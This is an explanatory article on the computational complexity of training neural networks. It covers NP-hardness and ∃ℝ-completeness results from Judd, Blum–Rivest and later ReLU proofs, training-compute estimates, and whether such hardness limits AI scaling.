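# The computational complexity of training neural networks, and whether it limits AI scaling

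## What is being claimed, and what do "training" and "NP-hard" mean?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing weights so that the formula's outputs match given examples. The computational complexity of training concerns how much computation it takes to find good weights, and how that amount grows with the size of the network, the amount of data and the accuracy required. The subject connects complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how fast the computation they require grows with their size, to the engineering of systems such as large language models.

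In 1988 J. Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given network has weights that reproduce a given set of examples. Roughly, that means nobody has a method that answers the question efficiently in every case, and few people expect one. Blum and Rivest then proved the same for a network with only three neurons. Yet companies routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. According to O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning*, practitioners ignore the hardness results and run gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, for as long as time allows. The resulting weights are good enough for image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

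### Two arguments for a limit

There are two arguments that AI progress must stall for computational reasons. They are easy to confuse because both are about resource requirements that grow too fast, but the evidence for each is different.

The theorem argument is that training has been proved NP-hard, and no efficient method solves an NP-hard problem in every case unless a widely held mathematical conjecture is false. The computation needed for training must therefore exceed any budget as networks and tasks grow. A more ambitious version is that no feasible procedure of any kind could learn human-level ability from examples. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects this line of thought and reconstructs its general form as follows. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, including deep network training, belong to difficult classes such as the NP-hard problems, and agents can solve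 such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent will therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, gain only slightly more from doing so, and have only a small effect on the world. The essay accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises, beginning with the claim that real tasks require exact answers to the worst possible inputs.

The cost argument rests on measurements, not a theorem. Developers have measured how a model's errors fall as they use more computation in training, and each further gain takes a multiple of the computation that the previous one took. Chips, electricity and money are finite, so the growth in computation must end, and according to this argument, progress must end too. The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, made a related argument using an assumed rate instead of a measured one. He supposed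 that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, and set the intelligence of the human team that builds the first AI at 1. If that AI has intelligence 2, it can apply twice the team's effort, which is enough to design a successor of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. The successor has about 70% of its designer's intelligence, and later generations fall back towards 1. Naam was arguing against the idea of sudden, runaway self-improvement, and his calculation left out new hardware from outside.

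Either argument could fail without undermining the other. A proof that all NP problems have fast algorithms would not change the measurements of the resources past training runs used, and the hardness theorems would still be true if every gain in performance took few resources.

### A network with three neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In most of the theorems about training, that function is ReLU, written max(0, x), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

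Take a network with one input, x, and three neurons. Two "hidden" neurons compute max(0, w₁x) and max(0, w₂x). The third, the output neuron, multiplies their results by v₁ and v₂ and adds them (without a ReLU of its own):

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Suppose the network should learn the absolute value of a number from two examples: the input 2 should give 2, and the input −1 should give 1. The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = v₂ = 1 do this exactly. Training has to find these weights, or others as good, starting from different ones, such as w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.5, v₁ = v₂ = 1. With those starting weights, the network outputs 1 instead of 2 for the first example and 0.5 instead of 1 for the second. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, so lower is better. A common choice is the sum of the squared errors, which here is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

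Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, calculus gives a slope: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little and the others stayed put. Each weight then moves against its slope, by an amount proportional to it. One step, with the slopes multiplied by 0.1, looks like this:

| Weight | Start | Slope of the loss | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −4 | 0.9 |
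| w₂ | −0.5 | +1 | −0.6 |
| v₁ | 1 | −2 | 1.2 |
| v₂ | 1 | −0.5 | 1.05 |

The outputs are now 2.16 and 0.63, and the loss has fallen from 1.25 to about 0.16. More steps would bring it close to zero. Training a large language model follows the same procedure, but with billions of weights and a fresh batch of text fragments as the examples at each step.

Suppose training instead starts with w₁ and w₂ both at 0.5, and v₁ = v₂ = 1 as before. The network now gets the first example exactly right. On the input −1, however, both hidden neurons return zero, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. No small change to any of the four weights alters that output, so all four slopes are zero and gradient descent stops where it began, even though other weights would give a loss of zero. O'Reilly notes that for simpler models such as logistic regression, mathematicians can guarantee that a polynomial-time method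 finds the best model. People who train deep networks have no such guarantee, and cannot tell afterwards whether better weights exist.

### The price of a training run

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run, with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out the slopes takes about four more operations.

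GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take ten years to do this at full speed, and a thousand such chips would take less than four days.

The developer knows the amount of computation before the run starts, because it depends only on the size of the network and the amount of text, not on the final loss. It is also polynomial, meaning that a fixed power of the input size bounds it. For example, doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the computation. This doesn't conflict with any hardness theorem, because the formula gives the computation for a set number of steps, while the theorems concern the computation needed to guarantee reaching weights that meet a stated standard. The formula doesn't predict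 how good the weights will be after those steps. The computation for an exhaustive search would grow exponentially with the number of weights. Even if each of GPT-3's weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 175 billion combinations to try.

### P, NP and reductions

A university wants to give each of its exams a time slot so that no student has two exams at once. It has a list of every pair of exams that share a student.

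With two slots, this is easy. We start by putting any exam in the morning. Every exam that clashes with it must go in the afternoon, every exam that clashes with one of those must go in the morning, and so on. If any exams are left over, we repeat the process starting with one of them. This either produces a timetable or forces some exam into both slots, in which case no timetable exists. The work grows in proportion to the number of exams and clashes. Complexity theorists put a yes-or-no problem in the class P, for polynomial time, if some method always solves it in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n or n³.

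With three slots, placing one exam no longer determines where the exams that clash with it must go. An exam that clashes with one in the first slot can go in the second or the third, and a wrong choice may come to light only much later. Trying every assignment of 50 exams would mean 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, timetables, more than twice the number of operations in GPT-3's training run. Cleverer methods are far faster, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time in every case. Checking a finished timetable is still quick, because it only requires going down the list of clashes to confirm that no pair shares a slot. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean P = NP, is an open question.

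A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that keeps the answer the same. ZDNET's *Can generative AI solve computer science's greatest unsolved problem?* uses sudoku to illustrate NP, and sudoku can be translated into exam scheduling. Each cell becomes an exam, each of the nine digits becomes a time slot, and two exams clash if their cells share a row, a column or a box. To represent the printed clues, we add nine exams that all clash with one another, so that each takes a different slot and marks one digit. A cell with a printed 5 clashes with every marker except the one for 5. Any valid timetable then gives a solution to the sudoku. A fast method for timetables with any number of slots would therefore give a fast method for sudoku, and in that sense scheduling is at least as hard.

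A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, as scheduling with three slots is. To prove that training is NP-hard, theorists translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into a network and a set of examples, so that suitable weights exist exactly when the original problem has a solution. An efficient training method that never failed could then be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, including exam scheduling and sudoku.

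Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so each of these hardness results carries the condition "unless P = NP". Still, P ≠ NP is widely believed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for believing it. First, many people have tried and failed to find fast methods for NP-complete problems. Second, a fast method for satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, would put all of NP in P. The post describes the second reason as more compelling but says that neither is a proof. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.

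That figure dates from November 2026, the month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns computations built only from additions and multiplications. Both proofs came with machine-checked versions, but Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked its proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Experts disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is now near. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the new result provides no technique for unrestricted computation and that P versus NP remains far out of reach. A day later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

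A proof of P ≠ NP is still a long way off. In December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported a claimed lower bound for general circuits, which are made of logic gates, on the task of finding duplicates in a list. The bound grows only slightly faster than linearly, but it would be a breakthrough if independent specialists confirmed it. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out running times of n², n³ and every other fixed power.

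The safe reading of "NP-hard" is that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Many people read it as "takes exponential time", as ZDNET does when it states that the time to solve a sudoku grows exponentially with the grid. That stronger claim is unproved, and recent work on the exponential time hypothesis gives reason to be careful with it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that every method for 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, published proofs that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's algorithm is still slower than any polynomial, but faster than every exponential of that form. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) took the hypothesis to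 be dead, while admitting that its author had not verified the proof. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reported in early November that both proofs had passed machine checks, but that the three experts organizing a review, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, had not yet ruled. The result does not make any practical solver faster. By the outside estimates that Alkan cites, the machine-checked version of OpenAI's method gives an advantage only beyond roughly 10^2,389 variables.

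### What a thousandfold increase buys

Complexity theorists care about the line between polynomial and faster growth because it determines how much extra compute helps. For example, if someone can solve problems of size 100 and then gets a thousand times more compute, the growth rate determines how much larger a problem they can solve.

| Cost grows as | What 1,000 times more compute buys | Size 100 becomes |
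|---|---|---|
| n | problems 1,000 times larger | 100,000 |
| n³ | problems 10 times larger | 1,000 |
| n¹⁰ | problems about 2 times larger | about 200 |
| 2ⁿ | about 10 more units of size | about 110 |

In the last row, a thousandfold increase in computation adds about 10 to the problem size, however large the problem already is. Some growth rates fall between the last two rows. If the required computation grew as 2 to the power of √n, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than 2ⁿ, the same increase would raise the feasible problem size from 100 to about 400. Under the training rule of thumb, with parameters and tokens growing in proportion, a thousandfold increase allows about 32 times as many of each.

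The table also shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. A running time of n¹⁰ makes scaling up nearly hopeless, and for n from 2 to 58 it is longer than 2ⁿ.

For the exam timetable, "size" means the number of exams. Training has several sizes: the number of examples, the input dimension (how many numbers describe each example), the number of neurons and the accuracy demanded. How fast the work grows depends on which of these increases. A crude way to train the three-neuron network is to try 100 values for each of its four weights and test all 100⁴ (100 million) combinations on every example. Doubling the number of examples doubles the work. Adding a hidden neuron adds two weights, which multiplies the work by 10,000. Adding a second input has the same effect, because each of the two hidden neurons gets an extra weight. So does adding one more decimal digit of precision to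 all four weights. The work is therefore linear in the number of examples but exponential in the input dimension, the number of hidden neurons and the number of digits of precision.

Theorists therefore ask which quantities must stay fixed for training to be feasible. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) studies this question, starting from the fact that training ReLU networks is NP-hard when nothing is held fixed, even with no hidden neurons. Fixing a quantity does not always help. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a related task, finding the smallest network that computes a given function, is NP-hard for every fixed input dimension, even for networks with a single input.

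A company that trains a language model increases the number of weights and examples and accepts whatever loss results. The theorem argument applies to the company only if it needs the best weights or a guarantee of reaching a stated loss. The cost argument applies more directly because it is about increasing accuracy, and developers can measure how much computation each further reduction in loss takes.

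## How hard is it to find the best weights for a given network?

The hardness theorems concern a yes-or-no question, which Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, define precisely. The input to the problem has four parts:

- an architecture: which neurons there are, which ones feed into which, and what function each applies to its weighted sum;
- a list of examples, each consisting of an input and its right output;
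- a cost function, which gives the loss on each example;
- a threshold δ of zero or more.

The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives a total loss of at most δ over all the examples. In most of the theorems, each neuron also adds a number, called a bias, to its weighted sum, and training sets the biases along with the weights.

The absolute-value network from the first section has two examples: 2 should give 2, and −1 should give 1. For δ = 0 the answer is yes, because some weights fit both examples perfectly. If we add a third example that contradicts the first, so that 2 should also give 4, the best the network can do is output 3 for the input 2. This gives two squared errors of 1, for a total of 2, so the answer is yes for δ = 2 and no for δ = 1. Finding the best weights is at least as hard as answering the question, because once we have them we can compute their total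 error and compare it with δ.

The hardness theorems differ in which parts of this input can grow and which stay fixed, and in whether they cover examples that the network could fit perfectly. A small change in either can turn an NP-hard problem into an easy one.

### The first proofs

Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved that deciding whether a network has weights that get every example right is NP-complete when the architecture is part of the input. He also looked for easier cases among shallow networks, which have few layers but any number of neurons per layer. He used a graph to represent how the parts of the network that feed different outputs overlap. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if this graph is close enough to a tree, but it is still NP-complete if the graph is as interconnected as a flat grid.

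According to Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Judd's problem remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. But Judd's hard cases involve irregular networks that grow with the number of inputs, so small, regular networks might still have been easy to train. Blum and Rivest ruled this out for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. All three are threshold neurons, which output +1 if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The task is to decide whether the network can get every example right, and only the number of inputs and the number of examples grow.

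Their proof is a reduction from set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given some elements and a collection of subsets of them, the problem is to decide whether the elements can be split into two groups so that no subset lies entirely within one group. For the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, the groups {1,3} and {2} work.

To translate this into a training problem, Blum and Rivest give the network one binary input per element. The origin, where all inputs are 0, is a positive example. For each element, they add a negative example with a single 1, in that element's position. For each subset, they add a positive example with 1s in its members' positions.

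Suppose for now that the output neuron computes AND, so that the network's output is positive only if both hidden neurons fire (output +1). Each hidden neuron represents one of the groups. It gives weight −1 to the elements in its group and weight n, the number of elements, to all the others, and its threshold is −1/2. The groups {1,3} and {2} therefore lead to the weights (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3), which produce these sums:

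| Input | Label | Sum in neuron 1 | Sum in neuron 2 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| (1,0,0) | − | −1 | 3 | − |
| (0,1,0) | − | 3 | −1 | − |
| (0,0,1) | − | −1 | 3 | − |
| (1,1,0) | + | 2 | 2 | + |
| (0,1,1) | + | 2 | 2 | + |

The recipe works for every valid split. Each subset has at least one member outside a given neuron's group, and that member contributes n to the neuron's sum. The other members subtract at most n − 1, so the sum is at least 1 and the neuron fires.

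The reduction must also work in the other direction, meaning that a valid split exists whenever suitable weights exist. Both neurons have to fire on the origin, where the sum is 0, so both thresholds are negative. For each single-element example, at least one neuron must stay off, so the element's weight in that neuron is no higher than the threshold. We put the element in that neuron's group. If some subset lay entirely within one group, that neuron would add up weights that are all at or below its negative threshold, so their total would be too. The neuron would then stay off for that subset's example, and the network would misclassify it, since its label is positive.

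The proof so far covers only an AND output, but a threshold neuron can also compute OR. Adding a third subset, {1,3}, to the example leaves no valid split, because two of the three elements must share a group and every pair is now a subset. But a network with an OR output still fits all seven examples. One hidden neuron fires when the inputs add up to less than 1/2, the other when they add up to more than 3/2, and the output is positive if either fires.

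Blum and Rivest rule out this escape by adding three inputs and six examples, which have zeros in all the original positions. In the new positions, 101 and 011 are positive, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 are negative. If the output neuron computes OR, the hidden neurons can fire only on positive examples, and at least one of them must fire on each positive example. The origin is also positive, so one of the two hidden neurons must fire on at least two of these three positive examples. But the midpoint between any two of them is also the midpoint between two negative examples, so a neuron that fires on both positives also fires on at least one of the negatives.

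An AND output can still handle the extra examples if, in the solution above, neuron 1 gets the weights (1, 1, −1) for the new inputs and neuron 2 gets (−1, −1, 1). A threshold neuron with two inputs can compute only AND or OR, apart from flipping or ignoring one of its inputs, so the proof is complete. Blum and Rivest add that the problem stays NP-complete even if every weight must be +1 or −1.

A single threshold neuron is much easier to train. If it can fit the examples perfectly, its weights can be found in polynomial time with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. But Lin and Vitter, in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, proved that training is already NP-complete for networks with two neurons, one of them hidden.

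### One ReLU, then two

Nobody trains threshold neurons by plain gradient descent, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and gives no slope to follow. *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) gave the first hardness proof for a three-neuron network with a particular continuous function in place of the step. Proofs for ReLU came much later. Some papers had credited Blum and Rivest with proving hardness for ReLU too, but Goel, Klivans and colleagues, in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020), could not see how to derive it from Blum and Rivest's proof.

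For a single ReLU, the perfect-fit case is again easy. An example with a positive label y requires the weighted sum to equal y, and an example with label 0 requires it to be zero or less. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a perfect fit if one exists. When none exists, minimizing the squared error is NP-hard. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (Manurangsi and Reichman, 2018) proved this, as did Dey, Wang and Xie independently. In this result, the number of neurons is fixed at one while the numbers of inputs and examples grow.

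In Manurangsi and Reichman's reduction, the difficulty lies in choosing which examples to get wrong. The reduction is from set cover, the problem of deciding whether some k of the given sets together contain every item. Each set gets a weight, and an example labelled 1 forces one further weight to be close to 1. Each item gets an example labelled 0, whose weighted sum is this further weight plus the weights of all the sets that contain the item. The ReLU outputs 0 for that example only if at least one of those sets has a clearly negative weight. But each set also has its own example, which adds ε² to the loss if the set's weight is clearly negative, where ε is a very small number. A loss of kε² or less is therefore possible exactly when k sets are enough to cover every item.

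Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Goel and colleagues, whose paper absorbed the 2018 manuscript, show that it is NP-hard to approximate the lowest squared error of a single ReLU within a certain factor. For n inputs and m examples, this factor grows faster than any power of log(nm) but more slowly than any fixed power of nm.

Training a network with two ReLUs is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. The absolute-value network helps to explain why. If both output weights are fixed at 1, and the two training examples require an output of 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, exactly two settings of the hidden weights fit: w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, or the reverse. The examples therefore reduce the problem to a choice between two options, even though the weights can be any real numbers.

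Manurangsi and Reichman use one such pair of examples for each variable of a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With N variables, 2^N combinations fit these pairs equally well. Each condition becomes one more example, and with the help of an extra input, the network can fit it only if at least one of the condition's three parts is true. A perfect fit therefore exists exactly when some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every condition. Goel and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for every fixed number of ReLUs that is two or more.

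Unless P = NP, this also rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a loss within some multiple of the lowest possible. If a perfect fit exists, the lowest loss is zero, so even an algorithm that guaranteed a loss of at most a million times the lowest would have to find a perfect fit.

The output neuron in these networks only adds up the hidden neurons' results. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, studied Blum and Rivest's three-neuron layout with a ReLU at every neuron, including the last. They count this last ReLU as a second hidden layer. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network can fit labels of 0 and 1 perfectly. Their reduction starts from the geometric form of the AND problem above, which asks whether two planes can divide space so that one of the four resulting regions contains all the positive points and none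 of the negative ones. They add two inputs and twelve examples to force the ReLU network to separate the points in the same way. As before, the number of neurons is fixed while the numbers of inputs and examples grow.

### Two inputs are enough

In all the proofs described so far, the number of inputs grows. Froese and Hertrich (2024) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that training remains NP-hard with only two inputs if the number of hidden ReLUs grows with the number of examples. The network has one hidden layer and one output, and the question is again whether a perfect fit exists. The hard cases must have fewer hidden neurons than examples, because a network with at least as many neurons as examples can always fit them if they do not contradict each other.

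With two inputs, we can picture the network's output as the height of a landscape above a flat map. Each hidden ReLU puts a crease in the landscape along a straight line. Four ReLUs with parallel creases can build what Froese and Hertrich call a levee: a straight ridge of height 1 with flat ground at height 0 on both sides. If t measures the position across the ridge, its height is

max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2).

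At t = 0 this gives 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and at t = 3 it gives 5 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 0. Froese and Hertrich place examples around a point so that four ReLUs can fit them only by forming a levee through that point in one of a few permitted directions. The direction encodes a discrete choice, and the levees together encode a version of 3-SAT in which exactly one part of each condition must be true.

The proof concerns perfect fits, so it again rules out approximation within any factor. Froese and Hertrich leave open how the number of inputs and hidden neurons affects the difficulty of getting within a fixed amount of the minimum loss, a case that is harder to analyse.

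### Exact training when both stay small

If the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons both stay constant, exact training takes polynomial time. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee gave an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016). It finds the best possible weights for any convex loss, a category that includes squared error. For D examples, n inputs and w hidden neurons, its running time is at most proportional to

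2^w × D^(nw) × (a polynomial in D, n and w).

The formula follows from how the algorithm works. A hidden ReLU is on for some examples and off for the others, and the boundary between them is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on. There are only about D^n ways to divide D points with such a boundary, so w neurons have about D^(nw) combinations. The algorithm tries all of these with both signs for each neuron's output weight, which gives the factor 2^w. With these choices fixed, the network's output depends linearly on the remaining unknowns, and finding the best values is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a later extension to concave losses.

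With 1,000 examples, two inputs and one hidden neuron, the product of the first two factors is 2 million. It rises to 8 × 10¹⁸ with three hidden neurons, and to about 10³⁰³ with ten inputs and ten hidden neurons.

Froese and Hertrich's theorem implies that the number of hidden neurons must remain in the exponent, even for two inputs, unless P = NP. The evidence that the number of inputs must remain there is weaker. Froese and Hertrich proved that, for four ReLUs and a perfect fit, the exponent of D must grow in proportion to the number of inputs if the exponential time hypothesis is true. The October 2026 disproofs of that hypothesis would remove this bound if they hold up. A second result, that the exponent of D cannot stay the same for every number of inputs, would still hold unless a weaker assumption that complexity theorists widely believe is also false.

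Froese and Hertrich also found an easier special case, in which a perfect fit exists and the network's function must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Their algorithm for this case takes time exponential in w²n but only polynomial in the length of the data. Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen rewrote training as a single convex problem, which also gives polynomial time for a constant number of inputs. Froese and Hertrich said this does not contradict the hardness result for two inputs, because the method adds a penalty to the loss and may need as many hidden neurons as there are examples.

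Guarantees are also possible for networks with many inputs if a small, fixed excess over the lowest loss is acceptable. Goel and colleagues consider networks of k ReLUs in which each input vector and each neuron's weight vector has length at most 1. Their algorithm comes within ε of the lowest average squared error in time 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)), where O hides a constant factor, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of inputs and examples. For one ReLU, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the exponent a hundredfold. If a perfect fit exists, the exponent is only about k³/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

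Goel and colleagues also argued that no algorithm can improve much on this dependence on ε. Both of their arguments rest on unproved hypotheses, one about 3-SAT and the other about finding dense parts of graphs. If the exponential time hypothesis is false, so are both of these. The graph hypothesis would fail because the graph problem translates into a 3-SAT formula of proportional size. The algorithms and the NP-hardness proofs do not depend on either hypothesis.

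### Why the problem may lie outside NP

For training to be in NP, every yes answer needs a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The obvious proof is a set of weights, but the weights may have too many digits to write down. For example, in the equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on, the 100th number has about 6 × 10²⁹ binary digits. The solution to x² = 2 has infinitely many digits.

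The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, so ∃ℝ-complete problems are NP-hard. Most researchers believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. The fact that some systems have only irrational or very long solutions isn't a proof, because there might be another kind of short proof that a solution exists.

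Such problems can be hard even when they are small. Abrahamsen and colleagues mention packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A small system of polynomial conditions describes this problem, yet mathematicians knew only that the smallest possible side length is between about 3.788 and 3.878.

Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs, even when the examples contain only 0s and 1s and the threshold δ is zero. Their neurons output the weighted sum of their inputs, without a ReLU. The numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and examples grow. But the researchers chose the connections to make training difficult, and they noted this limitation.

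In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this limitation was serious, because the earlier hard cases would be easy to train if the networks had every possible connection. They then proved that deciding whether a perfect fit exists is ∃ℝ-complete even for fully connected networks, in which every input feeds every hidden neuron and every hidden neuron feeds every output. Their networks have two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Only the number of hidden neurons grows, along with a proportional number of training examples. Some of the training sets contain only whole numbers but can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights.

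With a single output, the problem is in NP. The short proof is a list of which hidden neurons are on for which examples, together with the signs of the output weights. Given this list, a computer can find the best weights by solving a convex problem, as in Arora and colleagues' algorithm. The problem is convex because scaling a ReLU's input weights by a positive number scales its result by the same number, so we can fold the size of the output weight into the input weights. With two outputs, each hidden neuron has two output weights and we can fold in only one of them, so products of unknown weights remain and the problem is no longer convex.

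Engineers have powerful solvers for large NP-complete problems, including some that can certify that no solution exists, but they train networks by gradient descent. Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their result explains why. If ∃ℝ is larger than NP, we should not expect methods built for NP-complete problems to work for training. This would explain why the solvers fail at training, but not why gradient descent succeeds.

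### Weights of limited precision

Computers store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so nobody trains a network with irrational weights. Bertschinger and colleagues thought training to within a small error might be in NP, because rounded weights may be good enough, but they knew of no proof.

*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies training when the weights must be fractions whose length in bits grows at most polynomially with the size of the training problem. Under this limit, training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete. It is still hard, but it is in NP, and the ∃ℝ results no longer apply. A computer can also compute the exact gradient for one step of gradient descent in polynomial time.

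Deep networks whose neurons apply a polynomial, such as x², behave very differently. If a network starts with 2 and squares it at every layer, the result after ten layers has 1,025 binary digits, and after 100 layers it has about 2¹⁰⁰. The weights are short, but nobody can write out the output. Squaring also allows a network to multiply, because

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²),

so a deep network can carry out any sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications.

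Doron-Arad and Mossel used this to prove that training such networks is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Under two unproved assumptions, no efficient method can determine even whether a single slope is positive or negative. That sign determines which way gradient descent moves the weight.

They suggest that the contrast may help explain why ReLU is popular. The evidence for this is weak, because the hardness depends on exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds each neuron's output to a fixed number of bits, and Doron-Arad and Mossel show that rounding makes the network's output and the slopes computable in polynomial time. The #P-hardness proof also uses an unusual loss function that picks out one digit of a huge number, although they prove a slightly weaker result with a standard loss.

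Restricting the weights to a short list of permitted values does not make training easy either. In *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, Doron-Arad (2025) proved under standard assumptions that the problem is outside NP for deep networks, even if the number of inputs, outputs and examples is constant. Weights from a finite list are easy to write down, so the difficulty must lie in computing the deep network's output to check them. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe the activation functions in this proof as highly discontinuous and specially engineered, so we can infer little from it about the networks that people train. For networks with one hidden layer, Doron-Arad proved NP-hardness when any one of the dimension, the number of examples or the number of hidden neurons is constant.

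### The results side by side

In this table, "perfect fit" means the problem is to decide whether the loss can be zero, or to find weights that make it zero when such weights exist.

| Result | Network | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judd | Any architecture, supplied with the examples | Perfect fit | NP-complete |
| Blum and Rivest | Three threshold neurons; inputs and examples grow | Perfect fit | NP-complete |
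| Manurangsi and Reichman | One ReLU; inputs and examples grow | No perfect fit | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Manurangsi and Reichman | One ReLU; inputs and examples grow | Perfect fit | Polynomial time |
| Goel and colleagues | Fixed number of ReLUs, at least two; inputs and examples grow | Perfect fit | NP-hard; no approximation within any factor |
| Boob and colleagues | Two ReLUs feeding a third; inputs and examples grow | Perfect fit | NP-hard |
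| Froese and Hertrich | Two inputs, one output; hidden ReLUs and examples grow | Perfect fit | NP-hard; no approximation within any factor |
| Abrahamsen and colleagues | Three outputs, specially chosen connections, no ReLU; inputs, hidden neurons and examples grow | Perfect fit, exact real weights | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | Two inputs, two outputs, fully connected; hidden ReLUs and examples grow | Perfect fit, exact real weights | ∃ℝ-complete |
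| Doron-Arad and Mossel | ReLU network of any depth | Weights of limited length | NP-complete |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Deep network with polynomial activations | Weights of limited length, exact arithmetic, special loss | #P-hard |
| Arora and colleagues | One hidden layer of w ReLUs, n inputs, one output; only the D examples grow | Convex loss | Exact training in polynomial time, with a factor of D^(nw) |
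| Goel and colleagues | k ReLUs; inputs and examples grow | Inputs and weights of length at most 1; excess loss of ε allowed | Polynomial time for fixed k and ε, with a factor of 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) |

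## What does NP-hardness rule out in practice?

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out only an algorithm that solves every instance of the problem exactly in polynomial time. An instance is one particular input, such as one network with one list of examples. So for every algorithm and every polynomial p, there are instances of some size n on which the algorithm gives a wrong answer or takes more than p(n) steps. The proof doesn't establish how common these instances are or how far off the answers will be. It also can't show that any single instance is hard, because a program that stores the right answer solves that instance immediately.

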